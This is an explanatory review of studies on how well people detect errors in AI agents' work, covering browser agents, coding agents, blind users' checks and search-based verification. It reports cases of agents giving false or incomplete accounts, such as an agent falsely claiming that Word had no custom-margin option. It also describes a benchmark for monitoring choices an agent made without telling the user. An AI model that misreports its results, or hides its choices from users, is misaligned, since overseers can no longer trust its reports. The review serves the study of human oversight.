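Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, which now ran on GPT-5. They reviewed four with the new interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. In one wrong answer, the agent calculated that annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art would save a group $195, when the correct figure was $265. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

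The researchers report the differences as Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Old | New | $g$ | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
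| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are so wide that the new interface could have made people considerably more accurate or somewhat less accurate. Only the last interval excludes zero, and it barely does. With this many comparisons, one such result could occur by chance.

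If the last result is real, the new interface made users' confidence less useful as a warning sign. With the old interface, confidence averaged 5.05 when people accepted a right answer and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one, so a user who felt unsure had some reason to look again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer distinguished the right answers people accepted from the wrong ones. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were likewise confident in work that contained faults they had missed.

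The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and then missed an error elsewhere in the run. One accepted a set of results after noting that the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

### Eleven missed errors out of 24

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't give a separate detection rate for the third study, but their averages are enough to calculate one. Twelve people judged four answers with each interface, which makes 48 judgments per interface, half of them on wrong answers. The accuracy figures correspond to 35 correct judgments with the old interface and 37 with the new one. The results include no false alarms for the new interface, so participants must have accepted all 24 right answers and detected 13 of the 24 wrong ones.

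For the old interface, the counts that fit are 13 detected errors and two false alarms. The confidence scores support this. For instance, 11 whole-number ratings adding up to 40 would produce the average of 3.64.

| | Old interface | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 | 13 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 | 24 |
| False alarms | 2 | 0 |

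On this reconstruction, the detection rate was 54% with both interfaces. The interface meant to help people find errors improved accuracy slightly, but only by reducing false alarms.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that review other systems' work, explains that a reviewer's accuracy can change because they have become better at telling right from wrong or because they have become more or less suspicious. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure. People who became more trusting would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors. Here false alarms fell and detections held steady, which would be a slight improvement in telling right from wrong if the difference were real. But the difference rests on two judgments, and the participants who made them were close to guessing, with an average confidence of 1.5 out of 7.

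### How many errors remain after review

A user might care most about how often an answer is wrong after they have checked and accepted it. Let $a$ be the share of the agent's answers that are right, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the share of right answers that the user wrongly rejects. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-D)}{(1-a)(1-D)+a(1-F)}$$

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and is right 80% of the time. At the old interface's rates, the user accepts about 92 of the 200 wrong answers and 733 of the 800 right ones, so about 11% of the accepted answers are wrong. With the new interface, the user accepts the same 92 wrong answers and all 800 right ones, so about 10% of the accepted answers are wrong.

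Without review, 20% of the answers would be wrong. Checking them roughly halves that error rate but would take more than 60 hours, at about four minutes per answer. The new interface's advantage is that the user no longer throws away 67 good answers. That advantage is uncertain because zero false alarms in 24 judgments is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 12%.

The rates might also differ outside the study, because half of the answers that participants saw were wrong. Someone whose agent is right 98% of the time would probably check less carefully, and the detection rate could fall well below 54%.

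### Why participants still wanted a search engine

Several of the agent's wrong answers left something out. One question in the third study asked for the highest-rated Isabelle Adjani film under two hours that was available on the streaming service Vudu. Magentic-UI answered that no film met the criteria, but *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. Another question asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions at their companies when they joined. The agent named one person, but the correct answer had three.

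A citation can support what an answer includes, but not the claim that the answer is complete, because that depends on pages the agent may never have opened. A user could open every screenshot about the one director the agent named, find them all accurate, and still not know that the agent had left out two people. The same problem affects any answer that uses "cheapest", "all" or "none".

One participant said of agents that provide citations, "We can only validate by the path they go through," and added that the web has many different sources. Another could check whether particular facts were right but had to trust that the agent's search was complete. Four people in the third study thought they would still need a search engine, as a sanity check and to find out whether information was really missing.

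The yellow question marks help a little, because they distinguish requirements the agent couldn't confirm from those the evidence contradicts. One participant in the second study praised the Specification display for showing what the agent had failed to find. But the question marks only cover gaps the agent recognized, so they can't flag a film it never considered.

A search engine lets the user look beyond the steps the agent took, but this check isn't fully independent if the user enters the same query in the same engine as the agent. Some participants were wary of the AI-written summaries that now appear above search results, and of agents that relied on them.

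### When people redo the task

Because participants in the third study could use the browser freely, many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Someone who has worked out the museum savings independently can check that number against the agent's, so the layout of the agent's trace hardly matters. The study therefore can't show how much the new interface would help someone who relied on it alone.

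It also suggests that 54% is a generous estimate for everyday use. People accepted nearly half of the wrong answers even though they could use the web and a researcher was running the session. Several participants said they wanted a quicker way to check, because they wouldn't make this much effort in ordinary life, especially when little was at stake. One admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems.

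*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes a later system meant to make redoing part of a task easier. The researchers first examined 96 agent runs and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run contained evidence a user would need to check the answer. Their software finds the pages with that evidence and reopens them as live websites, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location on the page and see the correct results.

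In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the average time to reach a correct answer from 168 to 130 seconds, and participants reported less effort. They submitted 46 correct answers out of 56 with HANSEL and 42 out of 56 with an ordinary display of the trace and source links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with the Magentic-UI interface, the evidence that the design saves time is stronger than the evidence that it helps people get more answers right.

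HANSEL automates work that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did by hand. It found 86% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so a user who looked only at its selection would sometimes miss a page they needed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a further problem, listing an agent's assumptions automatically. The benchmark tests whether monitoring software can identify important choices that an agent made without telling the user.

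### What users reward when they compare agents

If people accept wrong answers because the process looks good, research that uses their opinions to rank agents is also affected. For *Computer Agent Arena*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a website where a user sets a task and two anonymous agents attempt it on identical virtual computers. The user watches recordings of both runs, votes for the better agent and marks each attempt as correct, partially correct or wrong. The researchers analyzed 2,201 votes from 1,058 users on 12 agents, all now well behind the best.

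The agents that users judged correct most often also won the most votes. When a user marked both attempts as correct, neither speed nor the number of steps consistently affected the vote. Users sometimes preferred an agent that hadn't finished the task if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to fix its mistakes. Agents that asked the user one or two questions did better than those that asked none or many.

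Wang and colleagues also counted how often an agent's stated reasoning contained words such as "retry", "mistake" or "adjust". Agents that used such words more frequently tended to win more votes, which the researchers take as a sign that people favor agents that appear thoughtful. But these agents also tended to be judged correct more often, so users may have been responding either to better work or to a style of reasoning that good models happen to share.

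The users themselves decided what was correct, so any error they missed was recorded as a success. Suppose two agents each complete 60 out of 100 tasks correctly. The first fails in obvious ways, and users catch all 40 failures. The second produces plausible wrong answers, and users catch 54% of them, as in the third Magentic-UI study. If users never reject a right answer, they will rate the first agent as 60% correct and the second as 78%. The second agent is arguably worse, because its users will act on 18 wrong answers.

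Wang and colleagues had three people independently label 100 runs to test whether the judgments were reliable. Their agreement on correctness was fairly high, at 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different people therefore reach similar verdicts, but they could still be making the same mistake. Several participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers because the steps looked sensible.

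The problem is smaller for tasks with a visible result. One user asked for a password on a PDF and for the file to be reopened as a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this, and a password prompt appeared. Its competitor, UI-TARS-1.5, repeatedly failed to enter the password and wrote at length about its mistakes. This didn't win it the user's vote, because the user could see which file had a password.

Tasks like finding an aquarium price or a list of board members have no equivalent of the password prompt. About 42% of the tasks that users submitted to the website involved finding information, and for many of these, users who didn't look up the answer themselves could judge only the agent's process. Votes on these tasks may partly measure how convincing the agent's work looked.

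## Errors that give no visible sign: programmers and blind users

Programmers can check an agent's work more easily than most people, because they can run a program on any input and see whether the output is right. Yet in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people working with a coding agent, participants fixed only 28 of the 71 programs that contained a silent error. Blind users can't look at a screenshot to see whether the agent did what it reported. Comparing the two groups helps to distinguish errors people miss because they aren't paying attention from errors they miss because the evidence they check can't expose them.

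### Twenty-eight programs out of 71

The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. People checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well so far. Some chose to check less, while others realized only afterwards that they had. One said that finding a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

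In the main experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The researchers had planted a silent error in two of the agent's programs and a visible error in two others. The remaining two were correct. Participants had to get each program to pass a set of automatic tests before handing it in. Programs with a silent error passed these tests, while those with a visible error failed and had a comment pointing out the problem. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions, so a pass didn't guarantee a correct program.

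The researchers logged every prompt, edit and test. Smart glasses tracked where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing. The researchers used the logs to work out how far each person got in checking the programs that had a silent error.

| What happened | Programs |
| --- | --- |
| Participant ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Participant made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
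| Participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Participant's test exposed the error, but they misread the result | 5 |
| Participant noticed the error but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the error | 28 |

Participants therefore noticed the error in 32 of the 71 programs, a detection rate of about 45%. The Magentic-UI participants detected 54%, but on very different tasks. The researchers don't report how often people rejected or broke a correct program, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They report that participants readily identified the visible failures, which is unsurprising because nobody could submit a program until it passed.

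Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the error. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the program they fixed.

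Gaze and bodily signals didn't reliably distinguish the successes from the failures, but time did. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the programs they fixed and 5.8 on the others, although part of the difference must be the time the repair took. People who fixed the error also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated a lack of typing as a lack of attention would wrongly rate them as less attentive than the people who didn't fix it.

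### Generic and diagnostic checks

In one task, the program had to add up what each member of a gym-like business owed, taking account of refunds and cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. With some invented amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
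| A $50 charge that the business cancelled | $0 | $0 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

A test with a single charge is a generic check. It confirms that the program runs and gives sensible output, but its result would be the same with or without this error. Asking the agent to "check the code" is also generic, because the request doesn't name a possible fault. The test with a refund is a diagnostic check, meaning its result would differ if the suspected fault were present. Testing a cancelled charge takes more thought than rerunning the supplied example, but it can't expose this fault.

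Probability makes the difference precise. Let $p$ be the user's estimate, before a test, of the chance that the program has a certain fault. Suppose a correct program always passes the test and a faulty one passes with probability $q$. After a pass, the chance of the fault is

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

If the chance of a fault, $p$, is 30% and a faulty program always passes the test ($q = 1$), as with the single charge, the chance of a fault after a pass is still 30%. A user could run ten such tests and learn nothing about refunds, though they might well feel more confident. If a faulty program would pass half the time ($q = 0.5$), a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 18%. A faulty program always fails the refund test ($q = 0$), so a pass rules the fault out.

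A person has to think of a possible fault before designing a check for it. One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and found the error. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing program, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 11:00 and another starting then. Perhaps most people know what a refund should do, but fewer think to test a class that starts exactly when another ends.

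Knowledge of the subject seems to help. Beginners in Python fixed about 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to find an agent's mistakes just by using agents a lot.

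After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent errors they noticed through targeted checks rose from 31% in the first round to 54% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of programs), but in the second round more of those checks tested for something that could go wrong in that task. By then, some had also guessed that the study contained traps, and ordinary users don't get that warning.

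### From code to the browser

The same distinction applies to browser tasks. Suppose the agent in the zoo example used weekday prices and reported $208 for four visits. A parent who multiplies $52 by four will also get $208, but this doesn't check whether the agent used the right date. Selecting a Saturday in the zoo's booking calendar is diagnostic, because the price will differ from $52 if the agent looked up a Tuesday.

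Browser checks are often harder to set up than tests of code. A programmer can invent a charge and a refund, and knows before running the test that the total should be zero. A parent looking up zoo prices can't make up a test case like that. The nearest equivalent is to ask the agent for a price they already know, perhaps from an old receipt. Even then, a pass means less than it does for code, because an agent that reads one price correctly may misread another, while a program that handles one refund correctly will usually handle the next. Some actions also can't be tested safely, such as sending an email to see who receives it.

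The 45% figure comes from short programs with planted errors, so it doesn't apply to browser work. The rate at which people fixed the errors also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

### Approving plans that look fine

Many agents show the user a plan or ask for approval as they go. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this helps people trust an agent when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. The study analyzed results from 248 people recruited online, who each carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now long out of date. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could correct its actions step by step, a third could do both, and a fourth could only watch.

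Participants said whether they trusted each plan and each outcome, and scored a point for trusting a good one or distrusting a bad one. All four groups judged outcomes correctly 64% to 66% of the time, so involvement made no real difference. They judged plans correctly 50% or 51% of the time. Three of the six original plans had flaws, so a person who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%.

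The results by task show that participants in the two groups that couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of both the flawed and the flawless plans, so as a group they weren't telling good plans from bad ones. A flawed plan didn't always lead to a bad result, though. The agent usually repaid a credit card correctly despite an imperfect plan, so trusting that plan was often reasonable.

A currency task gives a cleaner detection rate. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. Every run failed in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, yet more than half of the participants in each group trusted the result. Only 48% of those who just watched and 44% of those who could correct each action distrusted it.

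User involvement improved some results and worsened others. When planning a trip, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 6% of runs on its own and in 23% when users could correct its actions. But on a simple alarm task where the original plan was perfect, success fell from 95% to 75% when users could edit the plan before the agent ran it automatically. Taking part also made the work more demanding and left users less confident.

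He et al. suspect that participants trusted the flawed plans because they were clear and orderly and covered most of the request. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", and later realized that a couple of them needed more work. Reading a plan can reveal many errors, but not those the agent makes while carrying it out. The itinerary plan, for example, was correct, and the agent went wrong only when executing it.

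### What experienced developers check

Professionals also rely on plans. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 who regularly used coding agents. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers put considerable effort into preparing the work, by writing standing instructions, agreeing a plan with the agent and splitting big tasks into small ones. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. They did most of their checking afterwards and had several ways to shorten it.

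Some developers read the plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the agent's summary and stated reasons. One developer described seeing at a glance that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". Skimming like this can reveal a contradiction in the trace, but it won't reveal a mistake that the agent has also made in its summary.

Developers also accepted code because it passed its tests. One argued, correctly in principle, that nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough, but tests catch only the faults they cover. In *Looks Fine to Me*, every program with a silent error had passed its tests, and one participant said afterwards that they had assumed the solution was correct because it passed.

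Finally, developers tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit", but they didn't know Go well enough to recognize a subtle mistake. Users of browser agents are often in the same position, because people tend to look up things they don't know.

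These shortcuts were at least partly deliberate. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a way to get adequate review from limited time. But they didn't check the developers' code for missed errors, so the interviews don't establish how adequate the review was.

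### Eight blind users and 1,258 commands

All these checks are harder for someone who can't see the screen. Blind people generally use a screen reader, which speaks the text and controls on the screen or sends them to a braille display. For *Are We There Yet?* (2026), Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues asked eight blind people to use a computer-use agent in their everyday work for three weeks. Most agents are designed for users who watch the screen, so the researchers built an interface called OLLA that works with a keyboard and screen reader. It gives audio feedback after each action and again when the agent decides it has finished.

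Participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 Windows programs, including Word, Excel and Zoom. The agent ran on GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. Four annotators judged the results from the recordings.

| Result | Commands | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent completed the task | 661 | 52.5% |
| Agent completed part of it | 431 | 34.3% |
| Agent made no valid progress or got a wrong result | 166 | 13.2% |

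The agent's 52.5% success rate covers only tasks that people chose to give it. Some participants avoided banking and passwords, and some stopped trying a type of task after the agent had failed at it several times. The researchers didn't measure how many of the 597 unsuccessful attempts users recognized as failures, so there is no detection rate.

Partly completed tasks are especially hard to check. On average, the agent completed 68% of the necessary steps before it went wrong, so a user who examined the document would find much of the work correct. For instance, when asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, the agent sometimes changed only the font.

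### How a blind user finds out

OLLA's audio feedback can indicate that the agent has clicked something or judged the task finished. But the feedback depends on the agent, so it can report success when the agent has made a mistake. To find out what happened to the document, the user has to go through it with the screen reader, which is a better source because it gets its information from Word or Excel rather than from the agent. The screen reader isn't fully independent, since OLLA's agent also uses the labels that Windows programs provide for accessibility software. A mislabeled button could cause errors in both.

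*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, describes how laborious this can be. Participants following written instructions from AI systems carried out each step, listened to the screen reader, and often went back to make sure they hadn't broken anything. One participant tried the suggested steps for changing a screen-reader setting, "but nothing happened". They repeated the steps two or three times in case they had missed something, then decided the instructions were wrong. They could tell from the silence that something had failed, but not whether the fault was theirs. First-time users of Operator had the same trouble when it froze.

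Some of the failures that Kodandaram and colleagues recorded would be much easier to find this way than others. The researchers didn't test this, so the last column below is an inference from how screen readers work.

| Request | What the agent did | How a screen-reader user could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save a file as a PDF | Chose PDF but never pressed the final Save button | Look for the file, which isn't there |
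| Create a new sheet in Excel | Kept creating extra sheets | Go through the sheet tabs |
| Center the page number in the footer | Aligned it to the right | Ask the screen reader for the alignment |
| Set custom margins in Word | Reported that no matching option existed | Search Word's menus for the option |

An ordinary check will find the missing PDF and the extra sheets. The misaligned footer is harder for a blind user to catch, because the screen reader reads the page number aloud correctly wherever it is on the page. A sighted user might notice the mistake at a glance, but a blind user needs a diagnostic check and has no reason to run one without already suspecting the alignment.

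The false report about Word's margins may be the error most likely to go unnoticed. A blind user who believes it will give up or settle for standard margins. To check it, they would have to search unfamiliar menus by ear, the work they had hoped to avoid. Sighted users can also accept a false claim that something doesn't exist, as with the film that Magentic-UI failed to find, but they can usually search the menus faster.

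### Skeptical users who still miss errors

In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI assistants to analyze spreadsheet data, write formulas and make charts. All 12 checked the output and said they never fully trusted it. They inspected cells, sorted and searched the data, asked the AI further questions, and compared the results with what they already knew. Nine also gave the output to a different AI system.

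The researchers observed 18 errors, 15 of them in visual tasks, such as a chart with part of its content cut off or cells in the wrong color. About half of the visual errors (seven or eight) went unnoticed, even though participants were actively looking for mistakes. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. For visual tasks, 11 of the 12 participants said they would ask a sighted person.

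Blind users rely on similar substitutes when AI describes images or reads text for them. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a measurement error because they knew the subject; the system gave no warning. In *Say It My Way* (2026), people often accepted text that an AI had read to them, but for medication labels and medical reports they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. But participants in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) sometimes got conflicting answers from two apps and had no way to tell which was right.

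The diary study's participants wanted more help from the agent, including descriptions of what had changed after an action. One wanted it to ask "before clicking something important". A description of the change would be more useful than an announcement that the task was done, because the user could compare it with the request. For example, a user told that the page number was now on the right would know at once whether that was what they had asked for. The software would have to base the description on the document, not on the agent's plan.

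### Attention or evidence

A classic explanation for missed errors in automation research is that people pay less attention to a system that is usually right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed studies of two related problems. Complacency means monitoring a system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias means giving a system's advice too much weight, which leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Both affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

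Some results in *Looks Fine to Me* fit this explanation. Participants missed silent errors even though the instructions had warned them about the tests. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. A single success may have made them less watchful, but the one-in-11 figure comes from just six people. Overall, participants did about as well on silent errors that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%).

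But the agents in these studies were often wrong. Four of the six programs in the experiment were faulty when the agent delivered them, and OLLA's agent failed to complete almost half its tasks. The programmers also worked on one task at a time, without the competing work that produces complacency. They still missed more than half of the silent errors, so complacency about a reliable system can't be the main reason.

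Their checks point more toward a lack of usable evidence. Only six of the 71 programs received no checks beyond the compulsory tests. On ten others, participants made a targeted check but missed the error because they tested for the wrong problem or misread the result. The 23 programs that received only general checks are ambiguous. Some people may not have cared enough to go further, and one said the tasks felt low in stakes. Others may not have known what to test. Skilled programmers did better, which suggests that knowledge mattered. So does the improvement in the second round, when people checked about as often but chose better checks.

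The spreadsheet study of blind users also supports this reading. Participants were skeptical and checked everything, but they still missed about half of the visual errors. More effort wouldn't have helped much unless it led them to a source that could show the error.

Users will probably pay less attention as agents improve and catch an even smaller share of the errors, but none of these experiments used an agent reliable enough to measure the drop.

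## Checking a claim with a search engine: what experiments found

A search engine is the easiest outside source for most people to consult. One user told an agent that it should have searched Google, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies said they would still need a search engine to check an agent's answers. Experiments suggest that searching usually helps people judge what an AI system tells them, but in one large series of studies, it made people more likely to believe false news. Most of these experiments used written answers from a chatbot, not a browser agent, so they are better evidence of how people weigh an AI's answer against other sources than of how often agents make mistakes.

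### Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited online each judged 20 claims, half of them false. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool others. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia for each claim. A third read ChatGPT's short explanation of why each claim was true or false, and a fourth got both the paragraphs and the explanation. The last group read two ChatGPT arguments, one for each claim and one against it.

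People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly. Those who also read the passages got 73% right, and those who read ChatGPT's explanations instead got 74% right. Reading an explanation was much faster than reading the passages. But although the two groups were about equally accurate overall, their accuracy differed greatly when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
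| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read only the explanation noticed 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted it. When they caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave readers without this clue.

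The group that got both the explanations and the passages most resembles a person who reads an agent's answer and then opens a source. They took slightly longer than the people who had only the passages, but caught 43% of the wrong explanations. The groups were too small to establish that the explanations made people worse at using the passages, but there was no sign that the combination helped. ChatGPT had also written its explanations from the same passages, so the two weren't independent. When the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, ChatGPT was right less often (68% of the time instead of 80%), and so were the people reading the passages.

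Participants read Wikipedia passages that a program had selected and did not search for anything themselves, so the experiment tested only how well people read evidence they are given.

The model was GPT-3.5, which was right about 78% of the time and is now of historical interest. The human results can still give a rough idea of what changes as models improve. Let $a$ be the share of an AI's answers that are right. At the rates in the table, someone who reads only the explanations judges this share of claims correctly:

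$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a)$$

Someone who reads only the passages gets this share right:

$$0.79a + 0.54(1-a)$$

People who read the explanation and people who read the passages are equally accurate when $a$ is about 0.70. If the AI is right 95% of the time, explanation readers are right 84% of the time and passage readers 78%, while someone who accepts every answer is right 95% of the time. So a person's own reading of difficult material is a poor reason to overrule a very accurate AI. A source that settles the question, such as an official price list, is much more useful for catching the 5% of answers the AI gets wrong.

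### A large car with too little cargo space

Product measurements are closer to the facts that people ask agents to look up. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people imagined that they ran a delivery service and chose between pairs of SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others used an AI search tool that gave a direct answer with no links. The tool ran on GPT-3.5 in spring 2023, so its error rate is also out of date.

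On the first four pairs, which were easy for the AI, people chose correctly 92% of the time with the search engine and 95% with the AI tool, and the AI tool cut the average time from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The task was to compare cargo space with the seats folded down, but the AI tool tended to give the figure with the seats up, which made the vehicle with more space appear to have less. On this pair, 93% of people using the search engine still chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the AI tool.

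The AI tool gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer on the fifth pair of vehicles, and all 27 accepted it without asking again about either one. The other 24 chose correctly because the tool gave them the right answer, often after they asked in their own words. Most of those who asked only once and got a wrong answer had pasted the question from the instructions.

The wrong figure was suspiciously small for a large SUV, but few people know how much an SUV holds. Participants therefore had less reason for doubt than Geoffrey Fowler did when Operator offered him internet access for $13 a month. They rated the AI tool as reliable as the search engine and liked using it more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1).

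The 93% shows that the right measurements were easy to find with a search engine. But the people using it never saw the AI's answer and had to look up the figures, so people who had seen the answer might not have found them.

### Searching after reading the answer

An experiment in *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to cross-checking. It had 560 Americans each read nine questions with AI-written answers and rate the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. Three answers were correct, three had a minor error and three had a major one. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The answer with a minor error said that gum can often block the intestines, and the one with a major error said that gum wraps around the organs and causes a sudden urge to tell jokes.

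One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search themselves, starting from a suggested query they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
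| Major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplied search results and people's own searches both made people more skeptical of wrong answers, but only their own searches also made them more confident in correct ones. As a result, the gap between the ratings for correct answers and answers with minor errors grew from 0.32 points without search results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. People therefore got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious of every answer.

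The answers with minor errors still averaged about 3.4 after a search, above the midpoint of the scale. About nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer, so people often had the evidence but didn't fully use it. The mistakes that agents now make are also more like these minor errors than like the joke about gum.

The answers came from models released in 2023 and 2024, but the researchers prompted them to make the errors, so the results don't depend on how often those models normally make errors. People who saw search results gave the AI a lower overall rating, whether or not they had done the searching themselves. A company that helps its users check answers may therefore make its product look worse.

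### When searching raised belief in false news

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) got a very different result in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They ran five experiments with American adults between late 2019 and late 2021. They selected popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites and had professional fact-checkers judge them. Participants then rated each article's central claim as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine.

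In studies 1 and 5, the researchers compared people they had asked to search online with people they hadn't. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table gives the effect of searching, in percentage points.

| Study | Articles | False articles rated true | True articles rated true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Up to two days old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Up to two days old | +7.1 | +2.1 |
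| 3 | The same articles as in study 2, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to three days old | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5 | Up to three days old, with a compulsory Google search | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every study. It also tended to increase belief in true ones, although the effects in studies 2 and 4 could be due to chance. So in studies 1 and 5, searching mostly made people more willing to believe what they had read and did not clearly improve their ability to tell true from false.

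In Study 2, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called an article true switched to "false or misleading".

Aslett and colleagues suspect that poor search results were responsible. A data void is a topic on which a search engine has little reliable material. It can arise when reputable outlets haven't covered a false story but low-quality sites have copied it from one another. Someone who searches for the story then finds several pages that appear to confirm it.

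In study 5, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results. When people searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. People whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites became more likely to believe the false article. People whose results came only from very reliable sites became neither more nor less likely to believe it.

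The wording of the search strongly affected the results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One headline included the phrase "engineered famine". Of the searches that used this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered".

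This evidence for the mechanism is only correlational. The researchers randomly assigned people to search, but couldn't randomly assign them good or bad results. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste the headline into the search engine, and they may have been more easily persuaded for other reasons. The fact-checkers also agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the "false or misleading" labels are debatable.

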